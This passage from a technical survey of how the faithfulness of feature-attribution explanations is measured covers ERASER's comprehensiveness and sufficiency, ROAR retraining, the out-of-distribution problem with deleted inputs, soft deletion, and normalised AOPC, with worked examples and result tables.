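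Averaging over cut-offs makes sufficiency look worse than at a single well-chosen cut-off. Suppose that keeping the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens of the same 100-token review lowers confidence by 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. The ranking is good, since the top 20 tokens nearly restore the prediction, but the plain average is 0.19. The average always includes the one-token cut-off, and few reviews can be summed up in one word.

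Short texts cause a different problem, because several cut-offs can select the same words. In the nine-word review, 1%, 5% and 10% of the words each come to less than one word. If one rounds up, all three cut-offs select the same word, and that word's score counts three times in the average of five. ferret skips a cut-off that selects the same tokens as the one before, so it may average fewer than five values. If no cut-off selects anything, it reports 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency, a poor result on both.

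The average also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A ranking with a fall of 0.32 at every cut-off has the same AOPC as the one in the table, even though a single word accounts for its whole effect and the evidence in the table's ranking is spread out. PyHealth, a toolkit for health-care models, can report each percentage separately.

### How attention, gradients and LIME scored

DeYoung and colleagues used AOPC to compare three attribution methods with random numbers, averaging the random results over ten runs. All four rankings for a data set explain the same model, so model accuracy does not account for the differences between them. For Movie Reviews, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI, the model was BERT followed by an LSTM, a network that processes a text in order. For the other three data sets, the model used GloVe, an older set of fixed word embeddings, instead of BERT.

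Comprehensiveness (higher is better):

| Data set | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

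Sufficiency (lower is better):

| Data set | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

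LIME has the best result on both scores for six of the seven data sets, often by a wide margin. Gradients do best on both scores for the seventh, Evidence Inference. LIME's success is not very surprising, because LIME, like the scores, relies on deleting words. The results are good evidence that LIME predicts the effects of deletion, but weaker evidence that it would also do best on a different kind of test.

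Whether attention or gradients perform better depends on the score. Gradients have higher comprehensiveness on all seven data sets, but attention has lower sufficiency on five of them. DeYoung and colleagues emphasised the first result, which agreed with earlier criticism of attention. Most of the sufficiency differences are only about 0.01, so they are weak evidence for attention.

Random scores do as well as or better than attention on sufficiency for four data sets: Evidence Inference, BoolQ, FEVER and e-SNLI. This is clearest on e-SNLI, where keeping random tokens lowers confidence by 0.487 on average, while keeping the tokens with the most attention lowers it by 0.583. DeYoung and colleagues do not explain this result. It may occur because attention weights apply to hidden states, which blend several words, so a position can be useful to the network even if the word there means little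 by itself.

The negative sufficiency values are mostly on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, which have the longest texts and the weakest models, with task scores of 0.429 and 0.471. DeYoung and colleagues noted that models that do badly tend to have poor rankings, with little difference between the methods. On Evidence Inference, even random selections have slightly negative sufficiency, so a value below zero there does not show that a method found good evidence. On BoolQ, however, random selection gets 0.005 and LIME gets −0.154, which means the tokens LIME picked made the model considerably more confident than the full article did.

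Attention did better at matching human highlights, with the highest AUPRC (the measure of agreement for rankings) on five data sets. On Movie Reviews, its AUPRC was 0.417, against 0.385 for gradients, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random numbers. But LIME was ahead on both faithfulness scores on that data set. DeYoung and colleagues took this as a sign that attention may be plausible without being faithful.

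The two largest leads for attention look doubtful, though. On Evidence Inference, attention has an AUPRC of 0.506, while the other three rankings get 0.016 or less. If every token had the same score, the precision-recall curve would have only two points, and the area under a straight line between them would be (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of tokens that people marked. For Evidence Inference, p is 1.3%, which gives 0.507. Attention's AUPRC on BoolQ, 0.525, is also close to what the formula gives. Both figures may therefore come from attention weights that barely differ across a long article, not from a good ranking. On CoS-E, attention is only just ahead of random numbers, so Movie Reviews and MultiRC are the better evidence that attention gives higher weights to the tokens people marked.

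These numbers have to be compared with the random results. In FEVER, attention gets a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random tokens get 0.034, so attention seems to add almost nothing. High values need the same check. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, scored the written reasoning steps of large language models and compared each selection with random selections of equal size. For one model on a sentiment task, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the selection beat only 20% of the random ones.

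### Variations in later work

Papers that cite ERASER sometimes use the same name for different quantities. For sufficiency, some report 1 − max(0, fall), which makes higher scores better and treats negative falls as zero. The 0.05 in the running example then becomes 0.95, and LIME's −0.154 on BoolQ would become 1, the same score as a fall of zero.

Basu and Chakraborty use a reversed, rescaled score. They subtract the model's confidence on an empty input from its confidence on the rationale and on the full text, then divide the first result by the second. If the empty input gets 0.50, the running example scores (0.85 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.875, so the same result can be reported as 0.05, 0.95 or 0.875. They also use a single cut-off, the top 20% of tokens, while ERASER averages over five.

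ferret's user guide says that both AOPC scores run from 0 to 1, but the library's code allows values from −1 to 1. Users can also choose whether to delete tokens or replace them with a mask token, and whether to set cut-offs by percentage, number of tokens or minimum importance value. Two people can therefore get different scores from the same library, model and explanations. Comparing published figures requires knowing each figure's sign, any clipping or rescaling, the cut-offs and the replacement rule.

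## Does deleting words test the explanation or only produce strange inputs?

Deleting one word from a nine-word review leaves something close to ordinary English, but ERASER's cut-offs can delete far more. Comprehensiveness can remove half of a text, and sufficiency can leave as little as 1% of it. Such fragments are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on whole reviews, meaning they are unlike its training data. The classifier's confidence may therefore fall just because the input is strange, the same objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about images.

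Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier that gets 76.68% of ImageNet photographs right, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

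### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and compute an importance value for every pixel in both the training and the test images.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
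3. For each version, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
4. Compare this accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number of pixels at random. A good ranking should lead to a lower accuracy.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. It ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top, and removed them from the top down. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, so a completely wrong ranking scored well. When the model was retrained on the remaining features, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless ones were gone.

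On photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

ROAR takes a lot of computing time. The experiments needed 540 altered data sets, and the researchers trained five networks for every setting. ROAR also evaluates an attribution method over a whole data set, whereas comprehensiveness can score the explanation of a single prediction.

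A more basic problem is that the explanation describes the original network, not the retrained one. A drop in accuracy after retraining doesn't necessarily mean that the removed inputs were informative to the original network, though Hooker and colleagues argue that they very likely were. Suppose an explanation of the earlier classifier, which called a review positive because of the word "acting", wrongly highlights "superb". The explanation could still do well in ROAR, because removing "superb" would make a new network less accurate even if the original one had not used the word.

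Redundancy causes the opposite error. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text, replacing each removed word with a mask token to keep the text the same length. Its example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the model relied on "great" and the explanation correctly ranks it as important. Once that word is masked, a retrained model can learn to use "liked" and do just as well, which makes the explanation look worthless. A result no better than random can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the data contain the same evidence twice.

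Recursive ROAR addresses this problem by removing a tenth of the tokens, retraining the model, recomputing the importance values with the new model, and then removing the next tenth. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so the next step removes it. On a set of long medical records, gradients beat random removal only in the recursive version. Across eight data sets and two kinds of model, none of the four attribution methods was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and were rarely worth the extra computation.

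A good ROAR result also doesn't prove that an explanation is good. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 of 81 with another. They attribute this to the shape of the removed area. Removing half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing half as one random rectangle left it with 28%. Presumably a network can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered gaps. The experiments used only images, so it is unclear whether removing runs of adjacent words has a similar advantage.

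### Why strange inputs matter

One could also reject the objection altogether. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that when a single trained model's confidence falls after some words are replaced, the replacement is without doubt the cause. A model trained on such texts might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model. On this view, the response to a deletion is a fact about the model like any other.

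Hase and colleagues accept this and conclude that the case against strange inputs needs a better argument. They argue that someone who reads that "superb" was important to a prediction assumes the model learned from its data to treat the word as evidence. But the training data don't teach the model how to handle texts full of gaps, so its response to them depends instead on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. It also depends on what Hase and colleagues call the model prior, the model's tendencies before it learns from the data. These factors then affect the explanation and its score, although nobody meant to measure them.

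Their example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. Testing an explanation means replacing the word with a mask token, so every altered input is the same lone mask token, which is not in the dictionary. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The explanation "superb" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 for the first copy and 0.05 for the second, even if the two agree on every real word.

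The argument seems right for anyone who wants to know what a model learned, but it is weaker for someone who only wants to predict how a particular model will handle incomplete text. The example is also extreme, since a fragment of a long review contains real words, and the model did learn something about those. Experiments would have to show how much the seed matters for ordinary texts.

### Five replacement rules

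If strangeness is the problem, a better filling for the gaps might reduce it. Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules:

- **Deletion** closes the gap and makes the text shorter, as in ERASER's definition.
- **Mask token** puts the model's special placeholder in each gap.
- **Zero vector** sets the embedding of each removed token to zeros.
- **Attention mask** leaves the text as it is but stops the network from attending to the removed positions. Unlike deletion, it doesn't change the position numbers of the remaining words.
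- **Marginalization** has a language model fill the gaps with likely words several times and averages the classifier's predictions.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on SNLI (the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI) and SST-2 (short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. Some of the fall comes from lost information, but that part should be about the same whichever rule is used to fill the gaps, so differences in the fall between rules suggest an effect of how strange the inputs are.

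The mask token and the attention mask did best. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points of accuracy for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa.

Marginalization regularly scored more than 10 points below the best rule, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. One reason may be that the fillers change the meaning. A language model that fills in "the acting is" without the rest of the review may well produce "terrible". The comparison was also uneven. For the other rules, the researchers removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction, but marginalization was so slow that they used only one set.

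### Training on partly deleted texts

Changing the training helped much more than choosing the best rule for filling the gaps. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens, and the choice of rule hardly mattered any more. On intact texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on Evidence Inference, and there was none on FEVER.

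Hase and colleagues argue that a copy of a positive review can keep its label in training even after all its praise is deleted, because a good model will learn to predict from the remaining evidence while accounting for what is missing. If a fragment like "the plot is" comes from positive and negative reviews equally often, the best prediction is a probability of about 0.50 that the review is positive.

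The new training changed the scores considerably. The table shows average comprehensiveness for LIME, integrated gradients, and random search, which tries many random selections and keeps the best-scoring one.

| Data set | LIME: ordinary model | LIME: trained on deletions | Int. gradients: ordinary | Int. gradients: trained on deletions | Random search: ordinary | Random search: trained on deletions |
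|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The largest fall is 24 points, for random search on BoolQ, where a score of 1.00 equals 100 points. Hase and colleagues explain that when inputs are strange, it is easier to find a selection that sends a model's confidence to 0 or 1. A high score on an ordinary model may therefore come partly from finding an odd fragment that disrupts its prediction.

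The new training also changed the gaps between methods. On SNLI, integrated gradients had a sufficiency of 0.44 on the ordinary models, far worse than LIME's 0.20. After the new training, integrated gradients had 0.33 and LIME had 0.27, so most of LIME's lead disappeared.

These results fit the argument about strange inputs, but they don't isolate the effect of strangeness. A model that often has to answer from fragments may also learn to use all the evidence in a text, so that any part is enough for an answer. Removing some of the evidence would then lower its confidence less, even if strangeness had played no role before. The lower scores probably reflect both effects.

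There is some indirect evidence that the training reduces the influence of the random seed. The uncertainty ranges for LIME's comprehensiveness, which cover variation between seeds and between test texts, narrowed on all five data sets. On MultiRC, for example, the range went from ±0.048 to ±0.022. However, the scores also became smaller, and Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the training removes the seed's influence.

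The method avoids ROAR's problem of testing a different model, but only if the developer deploys the model trained on deletions. Training also still differs from testing, because training removes tokens at random and the test removes the ones an explanation picks. Training on real explanations would remove this difference but could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. When Hase and colleagues tried it in only the last round of training, the scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary models. They took this as a sign that the training had worked less well.

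### Soft deletion

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, changed the deletion and left the model alone. Instead of removing whole tokens, they set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and aᵢ is its importance on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered embedding is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, with each entry of eᵢ drawn from Bernoulli(q)

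Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and Bernoulli(q) gives 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The sufficiency test uses q = aᵢ, so important tokens keep most of their numbers, while the comprehensiveness test uses q = 1 − aᵢ, so they lose most of them. With an embedding of 768 numbers and an importance of 0.8, a token keeps about 614 in the sufficiency test and about 154 in the comprehensiveness test. Neither test requires a cut-off, and two methods that pick the same top words but weight them differently can get different scores.

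Zhao and Aletras also rescale the results. Let d be the fall in confidence after soft deletion, counted as zero if confidence rises, and let d₀ be the fall when every embedding is zero. Their formulas then simplify to

soft comprehensiveness = d / d₀

soft sufficiency = 1 − d / d₀

with d measured after softly removing the important tokens in the first formula and after softly keeping them in the second. Higher is better for both, which reverses ERASER's direction for sufficiency. Suppose confidence is 0.90 on the full review and 0.50 with all embeddings at zero, so that d₀ = 0.40. If soft removal lowers confidence to 0.60, soft comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Soft sufficiency uses the same rescaling as Basu and Chakraborty's score.

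They compared the soft scores with the usual "hard" ones by diagnosticity, which is the share of cases in which an attribution method gets a better score than random importance values for the same text. Over four data sets and five attribution methods, average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 with the hard scores to 0.529 with the soft ones for comprehensiveness, and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. This is a clear improvement, but the figures are still low, since a coin toss would get 0.5 if there were no ties. Ties count as failures and may pull the figures down, but even soft comprehensiveness, the best of the four scores, favored real attributions over random values only slightly more than half the time. Diagnosticity also relies on the assumption that real attributions are more faithful than random ones.

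Soft deletion may only partly solve the original problem. Zhao and Aletras describe it as a special case of dropout, a training technique that sets random numbers in a network to zero, so partly blanked embeddings may not be entirely unlike what a model processed in training. But in the sufficiency test, a token with an importance near 0 loses almost all of its embedding. This is close to the zero-vector rule, one of the worse rules in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

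Soft deletion also created a new problem, because attribution methods with higher average values keep more of the text in the sufficiency test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this on film reviews with the language model Llama. Random importance values kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random values also got the better soft sufficiency score, 0.132 against 0.089, apparently just because they left more text.

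Huang and Chan's repair is to raise all the importance values sᵢ of a text with m tokens to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Values of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With α = 0.5 they become 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20, which average 0.53 and keep the same order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text, and the researchers repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95. With this correction, random values had the worst average sufficiency on both language models tested, but they still matched or beat several real methods on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan add that the altered embeddings may still differ from anything in natural text.

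### Making masks a normal input

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, took the idea of training on incomplete texts further. They used RoBERTa, a masked language model, which is first trained to predict words hidden behind mask tokens. This training usually masks only 12% or 15% of a text, whereas a deletion test may mask any amount, up to the whole text. Later training on a particular task can also erase what such a model learned about the mask token.

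During training for the task, Madsen and colleagues left half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of its tokens at random. Training this way did not lower performance on intact texts over 16 data sets, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks. When every token is masked, a model can be expected to do no better than always guessing the most common class. Ordinary models did worse than that, while the models trained with masking did about as well.

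They also tested whether the masked texts were still strange to the model. The test records the network's internal values for randomly masked validation texts, then checks whether texts masked according to an explanation produce unusual values by comparison. It found nothing unusual for the new models, except on a few data sets when every token was masked. Earlier repairs relied on the untested assumption that their altered inputs were normal. The test can miss differences, however, so this result does not prove that the masked texts are normal to the model.

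Faithfulness is then cheap to measure. One masks the top tenth of the tokens, recomputes the importance values, masks the next tenth, and so on, as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. The score compares the resulting performance with that for random masking. If r(x) is the performance with a share x of the tokens masked at random and e(x) the performance when the explanation chooses them, then with equal steps it is approximately

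relative area = Σ [r(x) − e(x)] / Σ [r(x) − r(100%)]

The score is 0% for a random ranking and 100% for one that immediately reduces performance to the level of a fully masked text. It depends on whether the model's predictions are correct, while ERASER's scores depend on the model's confidence.

On SST-2, gradients scored 40% and integrated gradients 45%, compared with 26% and 33% under Recursive ROAR, although the two tests used differently trained models. A method that masks one token at a time and ranks tokens by the change in output scored 171%. A method can score above 100% if it separates favourable from unfavourable words, because it can then remove only the favourable ones and push the model to the wrong answer. Methods based on masking did best throughout, which Madsen and colleagues expected because their models handle masks well. But these methods also use the same operation as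 the test, as LIME does in ERASER.

The main limit is that Llama, GPT and other models that write text from left to right are not trained with mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding these tokens in extra training, or telling the model in its instructions that parts of the text are redacted, but they left both to later work.

### Correcting the output

Many users cannot retrain a model because they reach it only through a company's interface. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the model's output instead. They found that removing parts of an input often pushes predictions towards one class. In their example, a classifier recognised a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the image and left the tumour visible.

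If z is the list of class scores before softmax, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, both fitted so that the prediction for an incomplete input matches the model's own prediction for the complete one. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing input, since the bias grows as more is missing. They tried the method on medical images, tables and exam questions. For the questions they used Llama and replaced words with a meaningless placeholder. The correction reduced the bias in all three kinds of data, and on brain scans it improved the sufficiency of LIME and of SHAP, a related attribution method.

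The improvement in sufficiency is weaker evidence than it looks, because sufficiency measures whether the model's prediction stays the same on incomplete inputs, and the correction is fitted to keep it the same. It is fitted to do this even when the evidence for the original prediction has been deleted. The correction uses only the class scores, so it cannot restore missing evidence, but it may hide some real losses. The resulting score describes the model together with its correction.

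### What recent studies use

Plain removal is still common. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, computes ERASER's two scores after removing or keeping the top 10% to 50% of tokens. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) also removes the rationale but divides the drop in confidence by the original confidence, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.40 counts as 0.56 instead of 0.50.

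Other papers fill the gaps left by deleted words, but they differ on what to put there. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which reports both scores for six models, notes that many implementations use a neutral replacement because deletion can make the input unusual. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses counterfactual embeddings, which put other content in the gap instead of a blank.

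The soft scores are more widely used than the repairs that involve training, probably because they work with any model whose embeddings are accessible. *Noiser* (2025) adapts them to models that generate text. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports hard and soft scores together, and *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) does the same for four BERT-type models and GPT-2. Dhaini and colleagues say that the soft scores have proven more accurate, but a diagnosticity of 0.529 only weakly supports that claim.

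Sun keeps or omits the top-ranked parts, counts how often the prediction changes, and compares the result with random selections of about the same size. This comparison takes little compute and helps with the problem of strange inputs, because texts with random gaps are strange too. If removing the highlighted words changes many more predictions than removing random ones, strangeness alone is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison isn't perfect, since a text without its nouns and adjectives may be odder than one with scattered gaps. It also stops working when random removal already ruins the predictions. In the ImageNet experiment, removing 90% of the pixels at random left an accuracy of 0.5%, so no ranking could have lowered it noticeably further.

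## Can scores be compared across models and data sets?

A human rationale stays the same whichever model is tested, so any change in its score from one model to another comes from the models. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) scored human highlights on six data sets with four kinds of model: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM; and RoBERTa. Four of the data sets were ERASER's Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The other two were SST, a collection of short sentences from film reviews, and WikiAttack, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors labelled for personal attacks.

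Human highlights often scored badly. In five of the six data sets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness, however, was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and much lower for the two older methods. One would conclude from sufficiency that human highlights explain the weaker models better, but from comprehensiveness that they explain RoBERTa better.

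Low confidence could produce both results, because it improves a model's sufficiency score and worsens its comprehensiveness score. Both scores measure how much confidence the model loses when words are deleted, and a two-class model that gives its answer a probability of only 0.60 has little confidence to lose, whichever words one deletes. On SST, the logistic regression model often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7.

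Some highlights left out necessary information. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and keeping only the highlight lowered the model's confidence by 0.995. In other cases the problem was the model. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. An annotator marked those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model's confidence fell by 0.998.

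A model's confidence can also fall without its answers getting worse. On MultiRC, keeping only the highlights lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.15 on average, but its accuracy rose. On SST, its confidence fell by almost the same amount and its accuracy dropped.

Carton and colleagues then removed random words from the highlights, a few more at a time, and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If a highlight repeats its evidence, a few of its words are still sufficient, but comprehensiveness drops quickly because each word returned to the rest of the text can support the prediction. If the words work only in combination, sufficiency quickly gets worse, but comprehensiveness holds up because the returned words are useless on their own. Highlights in Movie Reviews, SST and WikiAttack mostly followed the pattern for repeated evidence, and those in e-SNLI and MultiRC the pattern for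 combined evidence. Two data sets can therefore get different scores because their evidence is structured differently, even if the annotators were equally careful.

### The score of an empty rationale

A model's default prediction can distort its scores, most clearly on WikiAttack. Annotators highlighted personal attacks, so a harmless comment usually has no highlights. One such comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", has an empty rationale with a sufficiency of 0.029, which is nearly perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0. The model predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text, so giving it only the empty rationale hardly changes its output.

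Carton and colleagues correct for this with the same rescaling as in soft deletion. They call the fall in confidence from the full text to an empty one the null difference, d₀. Normalised comprehensiveness is comprehensiveness / d₀, and normalised sufficiency is 1 − sufficiency / d₀, so higher is better for both. They count negative falls as zero and limit both scores to between 0 and 1. If a model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.98 on a harmless comment and 0.95 on an empty text, the null difference is 0.03. The sufficiency of an empty rationale is also 0.03, which is nearly perfect before normalisation, but its normalised score is 1 − 0.03/0.03 = 0, the worst possible.

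The correction also accounts for the number of classes. If a model assigns equal probabilities to all classes when it has no text, a confidence of 0.90 can drop by 0.40 with two classes and by 0.70 with five. Without normalisation, a comprehensiveness of 0.35 would look equally good in both cases.

Normalisation changed several of the results. The highlights for harmless comments now had low sufficiency, as one would expect. On FEVER, removing the highlights had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but this difference mostly disappeared. On Movie Reviews and MultiRC, a similar gap between classes remained, so the model's default answer could not explain it. Weaker models also no longer tended to have better sufficiency.

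A small null difference, however, can inflate normalised scores. If confidence is 0.60 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one, a fall of 0.08 becomes a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.80. Logistic regression got very high normalised scores on SST for this reason, because its confidence was never very high.

The result also depends on what counts as an empty text. Carton and colleagues delete every word, while Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, set every embedding to zero. Either way, the scale depends on the model's output for an input that is probably more unusual than any partly deleted text.

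Normalisation also does not make the scores stable. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but its normalised scores kept changing. Two equally accurate versions of the same model, saved at different points in training, could therefore get different scores for the same highlights.

### The best and worst possible scores

The null difference doesn't show how widely a model spreads its reliance over the input. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models. Each computes a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. Both models output 1.0, and the weights are the correct attributions.

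Edin and colleagues calculate AOPC by removing the inputs one at a time until none are left and averaging the falls, whereas ERASER uses five cut-offs. For comprehensiveness, they remove the most important input first. The falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the model with spread-out weights, an average of 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the model that relies mainly on one input, an average of 0.90. For sufficiency, where lower is better, they remove the least important input first, and the averages are 0.50 and 0.35. The second model does better on both scores, although both explanations are perfect. The null difference is 1.0 for both models, so dividing by it does not change the scores.

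Interactions between inputs also affect the scores. Edin and colleagues' OR model adds 0.7 to its output if at least one of the first two inputs is present and 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. Their AND model adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present. The table gives the lowest, highest and average AOPC across all 24 orders in which the inputs can be removed.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Average order |
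|---|---|---|---|
| Weights spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Weight mostly on one input | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model scores 0.65 on comprehensiveness, better than the 0.60 for the best possible ranking for the OR model. Even the best ranking for the OR model includes a step that has no effect, because removing only one input of a pair doesn't change the output.

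Their remedy is to place each score between the two limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The best ranking then gets a comprehensiveness of 1 for all four models, and the best sufficiency is 0. This formula is from the paper's algorithm. Equation 8 instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give 0 for the highest score and −1 for the lowest, so the equation appears to contain a misprint.

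The formula aligns the two ends of the scale, but a score in between can still mean different things for different models. After normalisation, a random order averages 0.50 for the two linear models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model.

To see how much this matters for real networks, Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five data sets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach was typically around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

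They then compared rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it is reversed. The table gives the results for the longer texts.

| Data set | Order of models: comprehensiveness | Order of models: sufficiency | Order of methods: comprehensiveness | Order of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
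| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The order of the attribution methods within a model barely changed, while the order of the models often did. The coefficient of 0.25 for AG-News, a set of news articles, is less dramatic than it looks because only three models were trained for that data set, and swapping two neighbours already lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.33. The changing order of models matters little for ERASER's comparison of attention, gradients and LIME, because the methods for each data set explained the same model. But LIME's 0.437 on e-SNLI can't safely be compared with its 0.187 on Movie Reviews, since both the model and the texts differ.

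Some differences between models remained after normalisation. DecompX, an attribution method that traces each token's contribution through all the layers, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model on Yelp and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that words contribute independently, but they did not test this.

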